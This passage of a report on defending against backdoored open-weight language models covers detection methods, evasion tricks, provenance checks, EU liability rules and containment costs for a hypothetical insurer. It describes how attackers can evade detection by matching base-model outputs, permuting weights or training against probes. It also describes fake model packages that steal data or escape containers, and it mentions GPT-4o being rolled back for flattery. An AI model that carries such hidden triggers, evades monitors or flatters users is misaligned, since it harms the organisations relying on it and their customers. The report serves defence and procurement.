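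In 11 of 12 settings, this method put a word describing the backdoor among its first ten words. The researchers knew which words to look for, but a buyer would have to work out which words mattered from many lists. Some apparent detections were also misleading, because the trigger looked just as suspicious in a control model that had the trigger in its training data but always answered normally.

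Attackers can evade each kind of comparison. They can train the model to match its base on ordinary text, which hides the backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs. They can also reorder the model's internal units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes subtracting one set of weights from the other meaningless. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that resisted both tricks, so a buyer guarding against both would need at least two.

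The comparison also requires the right base model, and most models on Hugging Face don't declare a parent. More importantly, subtracting the base cancels out any backdoor the fine-tune inherited from it, so the method can catch a dishonest fine-tuner but can't check the base models that many companies depend on.

### Monitoring the model in use

A buyer can also monitor a model for backdoor behavior while it runs. *Sleeper Agents*-style models have distinctive activations just before they misbehave, and a simple classifier called a linear probe can detect them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an AUROC above 99% for such probes, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The paper also warns that this result may not carry over to other model families, or to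 a backdoor trained to avoid a known probe.

Building the probe doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the probe can't reveal anything until a triggered prompt arrives. It is therefore more useful as an alarm on a live system than as a test before purchase. *ConfGuard* (2025) proposes another alarm, which flags runs of tokens that the model produces with abnormally high and steady confidence. This should work better for fixed replies than for flawed code or wrongly approved claims, where the output can vary.

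False alarms could be expensive. The insurer handles 1.2 million requests a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 12,000 alarms. At five minutes each and $40 an hour, checking them would cost $40,000, nearly as much as running the model.

Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view of a model's activations by splitting them into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. The features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. The features that detected a trigger didn't necessarily control the change of language, so turning them off might not disable the backdoor.

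Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of working back from a known behaviour to an unknown trigger, partly with sparse autoencoders. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, so for now these methods are better for studying a backdoor than for finding one.

### Can a backdoor be undetectable?

In theory, a model can contain a backdoor that a buyer cannot find by sending it test inputs. The best-known proof, published by Goldwasser and colleagues in 2022, covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Their first construction uses a digital signature as the trigger, so the backdoor responds only to inputs carrying a signature that only the attacker can produce. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger it, which is practically impossible if the signature scheme is secure. Someone who could inspect the model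 might still notice the part that checks signatures.

A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. It relies on other standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and it applies only to certain simple networks with randomly chosen internal weights. The proof doesn't show that an attacker can make an undetectable backdoor by fine-tuning a modern language model, but it does rule out a test that could certify every model as clean.

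### What each test needs and costs

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that a typical person who downloads a model can only send prompts and read the answers. A downloaded package does contain the weights, but most buyers lack the skill to examine them or a clean model for comparison. A company that buys a finished product or uses an API can see only the answers.

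The costs below are rough estimates for a model with 8 billion weights. They assume $2.50 per GPU-hour and $800 per day for an engineer who already understands the method.

| Test | Needs the weights? | Needs a clean reference model? | Needs to know the behaviour? | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File scan and reading of scripts | Package files only | No | No | $200 |
| Benchmarks and two weeks of red-teaming | No | No | It helps | $8,000 |
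| Trying single tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | $1,800 |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Yes | No | For the final check | $2,400 |
| Matching activations (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, preferably from the same family | No | $4,000 |
| Subtracting weights (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, the exact base model | No, but someone must interpret the words | $4,000 |

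Labour accounts for nearly all of these costs. Trying 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts means generating 3.6 million short answers, which should take about 60 GPU-hours and cost $150. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how long their scanner takes, but it needs no training, and even ten hours on a GPU would cost $25. Activation matching requires a short fine-tuning run, which costs about $50 in computing.

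An organisation that automated the work could therefore test many models cheaply. For example, a repository could run Microsoft's scanner on its 1,000 most popular language models for $25,000 in computing, or $25 each. If all the models were clean, engineers would have to investigate ten of them at a 1% false-alarm rate and 200 at a 20% rate. We can't tell from the published tests which rate to expect.

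## What should procurement require, and who pays when a model is compromised?

When the insurer buys claims software, its lawyers read the contract, its security team questions the vendor, and finance approves a purchase order. An engineer who downloads a model for the same job pays nothing, so there is no purchase order and the model may never be reviewed.

According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), companies that take models from public repositories rarely record how they alter them, so they can't easily confirm what they are running. If something goes wrong, investigators can't tell whether the fault came from the base model, a later fine-tune or the company's own changes.

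A review should therefore start when someone wants to connect a model to company data or systems, whatever the model cost. The reviewer can first ask where the file came from, what the model will be able to read and do, and who will replace it if it turns out to be compromised.

### What suppliers promise

Many open-weight models come under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Users can generally modify these models, redistribute them and use them commercially if they keep the required notices, as Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* explains. The developer supplies the work "WITHOUT WARRANTIES OR CONDITIONS OF ANY KIND". The licence also excludes liability for most damage and doesn't require the developer to tell users about defects discovered later. A repackager may sell its own warranty, but hobbyists who convert models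 for free have no reason to offer one.

A cloud host that runs open-weight models usually makes promises about its own service, such as availability and data protection. For the model itself, it typically passes on the developer's licence, so a backdoor in the weights may not break any of the host's promises.

Providers of closed models often agree to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but this doesn't cover a fraudulent insurance claim that the model approved. Standard contracts tend to cap the provider's liability at roughly what the customer paid over the past year. The insurer's tokens cost $5,850 a year at GPT-5's price, so under such a cap it would recover less than 0.3% of a $2 million loss.

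Companies that sell finished AI products can also make customers bear losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan does this for losses caused by its AI agent.

A buyer that spends enough to negotiate should ask for:

- the name and exact version of every model in the product, including the base model
- notice before the supplier changes a model, and within a few days if the supplier learns that the model or one of its ancestors is compromised
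- a clean replacement, or a refund if there isn't one
- a higher liability cap for stolen data and fraudulent payments

Notice is probably the most useful of these for a small buyer, because it costs an honest supplier very little. A higher cap costs the supplier more and helps only if the supplier can pay.

### What the new European liability rules cover

The European Union has extended its rules on defective products to software. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it wasn't at fault, and AI developers count as manufacturers. The rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

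Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will apply for a time, as Eversheds Sutherland points out in *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). But a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. So a vendor that replaces the model in an existing product could change which rules apply to it.

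The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were late in preparing them. According to Jones Day, only Hungary had adopted its law by June 2026, and ten countries had published drafts. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company.

Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or destruction of data they don't use for work. Financial loss and breaches of privacy don't create liability by themselves.

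So if a backdoor makes the insurer pay fraudulent claims, the insurer can't recover the money under the directive. If the model leaks customers' letters, the customers can't use the directive either, although they may have a claim against the insurer under data-protection law. But if a company sells an app that advises people on their medicines, and a hidden behaviour in its model leads a customer to take a dangerous dose, the customer can claim against the company without proving that it was careless.

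If that company built its app on a fine-tune that a hobbyist published for free, the company will probably bear the whole loss. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and uploading a file to an open repository doesn't by itself count as commercial. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. It can't use the directive to recover the money from the hobbyist, because the directive allows recovery only from others who are liable under it. If the hobbyist planted the backdoor deliberately, the company could sue under other national law, provided it could identify the hobbyist.

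The open-source exemption applies less clearly to large developers. A company may release a model for free as part of its business, and the directive covers products supplied free of charge in a commercial activity. The directive's description of open-source software also refers to openly shared source code, but many developers publish weights without the training code. Courts may have to decide whether the developer of a popular open-weight model is liable for a backdoor in it.

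The directive also affects contracts between suppliers. If the app company had bought its fine-tune from a small software firm, the customer could claim full compensation from either, and whichever paid could normally seek a share from the other. However, the contract can waive the app company's right to seek a share from a small firm, so the app company should check for a waiver before signing. Neither firm can use a contract to reduce what the injured customer receives.

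Blaming the attacker wouldn't help the app company either, because a third party's actions don't reduce its liability for a defective product. It might instead argue that nobody could have discovered the backdoor. This defence depends on the objective state of scientific knowledge, not on how hard the company looked. If a published scanner would have found the backdoor, a company that never ran it would probably lose this argument. If no known method could have found the backdoor, the defence might succeed, except in countries that have chosen to remove it.

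The EU has no special AI liability law covering most financial losses. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, the insurer's chance of recovering its money depends mainly on its contracts, its own insurance and ordinary national law.

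### Other rules on models and software

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to, among other things, document their models for companies that build on them. Many open-weight models are exempt from that duty, but not those powerful enough for the law to treat them as a systemic risk. Stricter duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

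Fine-tuning a model can turn a company into a provider, but only if the change is large. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model. The insurer's fine-tuning run would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations by the 6ND rule, compared with 7.2 × 10²³ for pretraining. The threshold is more than 90,000 times larger than the insurer's run, so the fine-tuners and repackagers on the insurer's route would almost certainly fall below it too.

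The Cyber Resilience Act may eventually do more for buyers of finished products. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to take care when they use other people's components, including open-source ones, and to keep a software bill of materials. Those duties start in December 2027. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

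US federal procurement rules apply to agencies, not to private buyers such as the insurer. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to avoid dependence on one AI vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In January 2026 the same office dropped a government-wide requirement for suppliers to attest that they develop software securely, and left each agency to decide what evidence to ask for. A private company can borrow these ideas for its contracts, but they don't provide a test for compromised weights.

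### What hashes and signatures prove

Under the law, the insurer would bear most of its possible losses itself, so its own controls matter more than its legal rights. According to Help Net Security's report on Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint guidance of October 2026, organisations that run open-weight models may have to supply security controls that a closed provider would otherwise handle.

Under the guidance, they should "establish provenance before behavior", because testing can show how a model behaves but not which model it is. If the insurer tests a file thoroughly and an engineer later downloads a slightly different one under the same name, the test results apply to a model the insurer no longer uses.

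A hash, a short code calculated from every bit of a file, prevents this mistake because changing even one weight produces a different code. The insurer should calculate the hash of the file it tested, store it internally and refuse to load any file that doesn't match. A hash on the download page is less useful, because an attacker who takes over the account can replace both the file and the hash.

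A signature adds the publisher's identity. The developer uses a secret key k to calculate

σ = Sign(k, H(file)),

where H(file) is the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that σ belongs to that file. Someone who alters the file can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, even after taking over the developer's account on the repository.

Checking a model's signature works only if the insurer gets the public key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, such as the developer's own website. A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key signed the file, not that the weights are safe.

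A developer's signature doesn't cover a repackager's smaller copy, because conversion changes the file. The repackager can sign the copy, but that proves only who converted it, not that the conversion was faithful. The insurer can avoid relying on the repackager by downloading the original, checking its signature and converting it in-house. This takes an engineer about half a day, or $400.

When a model has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording the model's integrity as an open risk. That is sensible, but the record should include a review date and the name of someone who has accepted the risk. Otherwise, it will probably become a formality.

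### What a model bill of materials can add

Even a valid signature doesn't show which models and data went into the signed file. A model bill of materials records them. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) suggests it could list the base model, later changes, major datasets, models used to generate training data, licences, and anyone who can still update the model.

The company that publishes a model may not have trained the base model it was built on. Some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, for example, started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, while others started from Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own base models. A buyer who saw only NVIDIA's name could wrongly think they had avoided Qwen.

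For the insurer's fine-tune, most of the entries would come from a stranger's model card:

| Entry | Where the insurer gets it | How the insurer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and exact version | Model card | Compare the weights with the original |
| Fine-tuning data and method | Model card | Usually impossible unless the data are public |
| Models used to generate training data | Model card, if mentioned | Usually impossible |
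| Conversion program and settings | Its own log, if it converted the file | Repeat the conversion |
| File hash | Its own calculation | Calculate it again |

The insurer therefore can't verify much of this list, but the list is still useful when a base model proves compromised. If the insurer runs a dozen models and knows the declared ancestor of each, it can quickly find the ones to investigate first. Without the list, it would have to examine all twelve.

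Fingerprinting can test some claims about a model's ancestry. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit first compares two models' configurations, then compares patterns in their weights if the first comparison is inconclusive. Some of these patterns survive fine-tuning. VAIL, another company, compares how models respond to the same input.

Chang and colleagues, who work for Cisco and VAIL, tested both methods on Nemotron. For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a catalogue and calculated what share were Qwen models. They divided that share by Qwen's share of the whole catalogue, so a result of 1 means Qwen appeared as often as expected by chance.

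| Documented origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen's share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen's share of neighbours, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% (1.74 times chance) | 28.1% (1.89 times chance) |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% (0.99 times chance) | 20.4% (1.37 times chance) |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% (0.26 times chance) |

Both methods put the three groups in the right order, which is good evidence that traces of a base model remain after NVIDIA's further training. The averages are less helpful to a buyer with a single suspicious model. Among each model's 15 nearest neighbours in Cisco's method, the number of Qwen models ranged from one to five, both for Nemotron models built on Qwen and for those built on NVIDIA's own weights, so a buyer couldn't tell from that count alone which group a model belonged to.

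Comparing a model directly with its claimed parent may work better, but the study didn't measure how often that gives the right answer. VAIL's higher figure for NVIDIA's own models could also reflect training on text generated by Qwen models, which NVIDIA has documented for some of its work. Chang and colleagues therefore treat similarity as a reason to investigate, not as proof of descent. Even from a confirmed match, an insurer would learn only which family's problems the model might have inherited, not whether the model is safe.

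### Containing a model that passed every check

Companies can also limit the damage from a compromised model that their checks miss.

A good first step is an internal store of approved models. Someone downloads a model once, checks it, records its hash and places it in the store. Production servers can load models only from there. If an attacker later takes over the publisher's account and replaces the file, the new version doesn't reach the company's servers. The model also stays available if the original repository deletes it. But a bad model that passes the check stays available too, so someone has to watch for warnings and remove affected files. Ideally, the person who approves a model shouldn't be the one who wants to use it.

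A company should first load the model on an isolated machine with no internet connection, passwords or customer data. If the package contains a program like the one in the fake Privacy Filter, that program will have no such data to steal and no way to send it out. A separate machine is safer than a container on a production server, because one version of the fake Qwen2 models could escape from a container. Even if nothing suspicious happens during the first load, the model may still have a backdoor.

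Limited permissions are the most important protection against backdoors, because they work even if nobody knows that the backdoor exists. The insurer's model needs access to the letter it is answering and that customer's policy, but not to the rest of the database or the internet, and it doesn't need the power to approve payments. An ordinary program can send each reply to the address on the policy, so the model can't choose a different recipient.

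Ordinary code has to enforce these limits. An instruction such as "never approve a claim above $500" is only more text for the model to process, and a backdoored model may not follow it. A payment system that rejects every request from the model works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

A replacement plan limits how long the damage lasts. Suppose the model saves two minutes of a clerk's time on each of 100,000 letters a month. If the insurer had to switch it off and spend three weeks choosing another, the extra work would cost about $92,000. Testing a second model in advance would cost $12,000, which is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is at least 13%. The chance could easily be that high, because companies withdraw models for many reasons, including poor performance and licence changes. The second model should come from a different family, and the insurer should keep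 its test letters and any training data so that it can repeat the work.

Someone also has to notice when the plan is needed. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend watching for changes to the repository, new variants of the model and newly reported vulnerabilities. They also recommend controls, such as input and output filters, that a company can update faster than a developer can retrain a model. If researchers publish a trigger phrase, the insurer could add a filter within minutes to block letters that contain the phrase while it prepares the replacement.

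### When the stranger's fine-tune stops being cheapest

Excluding the cost of checks and any losses, using a stranger's fine-tuned model was the cheapest way for the insurer to keep its letters on its premises. It cost $54,000 in the first year, compared with $108,000 for fine-tuning an open base model.

Both downloads need a file scan, a run of Microsoft's scanner and two weeks of red-teaming, which cost $10,600 in total. The stranger's fine-tune should also go through the two comparisons with clean models, for another $8,000. That brings its cost to $72,600, which is $46,000 less than the $118,600 for the insurer's own fine-tune.

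The next step is to add the expected loss,

E = p × L,

where L is the damage from a compromise and p is the extra chance of suffering it because the insurer used the stranger's model. The base model could also contain a backdoor, but both options share that risk, so it mostly cancels out. The stranger's fine-tune is cheaper as long as p × L is below $46,000.

Suppose the model can read every customer's records, approve claims and send email, and a compromise would cost $2 million. The break-even value of p is then $46,000/$2 million, or 2.3%. If the insurer imposes the limits described above, a compromise might cost $100,000, mostly for investigating it, correcting bad letters and working without the model. The break-even value then rises to $46,000/$100,000, or 46%.

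| Extra chance of a compromise | Stranger's fine-tune, wide permissions | Stranger's fine-tune, narrow permissions | Insurer's own fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $72,600 | $72,600 | $118,600 |
| 1% | $92,600 | $73,600 | $118,600 |
| 2.3% | $118,600 | $74,900 | $118,600 |
| 5% | $172,600 | $77,600 | $118,600 |
| 46% | $992,600 | $118,600 | $118,600 |

The two loss figures are invented, and a company with more valuable records would have a lower break-even point. But unless the limits are much less effective than assumed here, permissions affect the answer more than any plausible change in the cost of checking.

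The insurer saves the $46,000 only once, but it faces the risk for as long as it uses the model. If it keeps the model for three years with wide permissions, the break-even point falls to about 0.8% a year. A stranger's fine-tune therefore looks better for a short trial than for a system the insurer expects to keep.

p also depends on how good the tests are. Suppose the insurer cautiously assumes that any backdoor its tests miss will cause the full $2 million loss. If the tests detect 88% of backdoors, the stranger's fine-tune is still the cheaper option as long as its chance of containing a backdoor before testing is no more than 16%. If they detect only 20%, that limit falls to 2.9%. The insurer doesn't know which detection rate applies.

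It is easier to justify limiting permissions than to estimate p. If two weeks of engineering cost $8,000 and reduce the possible loss by $1.9 million, the work pays for itself once the chance of a compromise from any source exceeds about 0.4%. The limits also reduce the damage from ordinary mistakes.

Asking a clerk to approve every reply is much more expensive. At ten seconds each, checking 1.2 million replies a year would cost about $133,000. The risk of backdoors alone would justify that cost only if the checks removed a nearly 7% chance of losing $2 million. The insurer could instead send clerks only the replies that concern large sums or a change of bank details.

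### When strict reviews backfire

A slow or expensive review gives employees a reason to avoid it. Downloading a model takes a few minutes, and an engineer with a deadline may not wait six weeks for permission. Help Net Security notes that unapproved use of outside models is already making companies' software supply chains harder to track.

A stricter review can therefore leave the company less safe. Suppose an unreviewed model has a 3% chance of causing a serious loss. A quick review reduces this to 1%, and 5% of teams avoid it. The average risk is then

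0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 3% = 1.1%.

A thorough review reduces the risk to 0.5%, but 30% of teams avoid it, so the average risk is 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 3% = 1.25%. In this example, the thorough review is worse for the company once more than 24% of teams avoid it. These numbers are invented, but a company can estimate its own by comparing the models on its servers with the models it has approved.

Procurement should match its checks to the harm a model could do, rather than review every model lightly. A model that summarises public reports on an isolated laptop needs little more than a file scan and a recorded hash. One that reads customers' medical details needs thorough testing, and one that can move money needs strict limits whatever the tests find. Using the internal store should also be easier than using Hugging Face. If the store already has a tested, quantised copy of each popular model, engineers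 have less reason to download a repackager's file for convenience.

### Are closed models safer?

A company could avoid strangers' files by paying for a closed model. Guillaume Princen, an Anthropic executive, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if buyers agree. Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation replies that both kinds have vulnerabilities and that people can fix the ones they can see. He adds that the business using a model is responsible for securing the whole system.

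One advantage of closed models is that fewer outsiders handle the weights, so the insurer's route no longer includes the fine-tuner or the repackager. Another is that the provider can correct a fault for all its customers at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back in 2025 after an update made it too flattering. OpenAI couldn't have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month, because it doesn't control the copies.

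But closed models concentrate risk too. OpenAI and Anthropic each have more than 40% of the businesses in Ramp's data as customers, so a compromise at either could affect many companies at once. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Microsoft's scanner doesn't work on proprietary models, because outsiders can't examine their weights. Splunk's *Beyond Open Weights* also lists concentration, limited outside scrutiny and dependence on the provider's controls as risks of closed models.

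The provider's ability to change a closed model also has a drawback, because the insurer may test one version and receive another a month later. As Shivam explains in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, a company with an open-weight model can keep the file it tested and go on using it even if the developer withdraws the model or changes its terms. A customer of a closed provider can ask for a fixed version, but usually has to trust the provider to keep it unchanged and available.

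Open weights let outsiders help check a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says they allow widespread red-teaming and reduce market concentration, but also pose unique risks. The benefit of outside checking goes mainly to popular models from known developers, because few researchers are likely to examine a fine-tune with 28 downloads.

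Shared tests may make it easier to compare the two kinds of supplier. In December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for measuring and reducing risks in models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the risk categories behind Model Risk Bench are now used in the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which ranks both open-weight and proprietary models. The index tests how models respond to harmful and legitimate requests, so it should help a buyer compare safeguards, but it would be much less likely to reveal a backdoor with a secret trigger.

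The choice of publisher probably matters more to the insurer than whether the weights are open. If the insurer converts and fine-tunes a known developer's original release itself, it involves nearly as few strangers as it would with a closed model. It also gets a fixed file that it and others can examine. This option costs $46,000 more in the first year than a stranger's fine-tune, even counting the extra checks on the stranger's model. A company without the staff to run a model securely may still be safer with a closed provider, especially if it can negotiate prompt notice of problems and never gives the model permission to move money.
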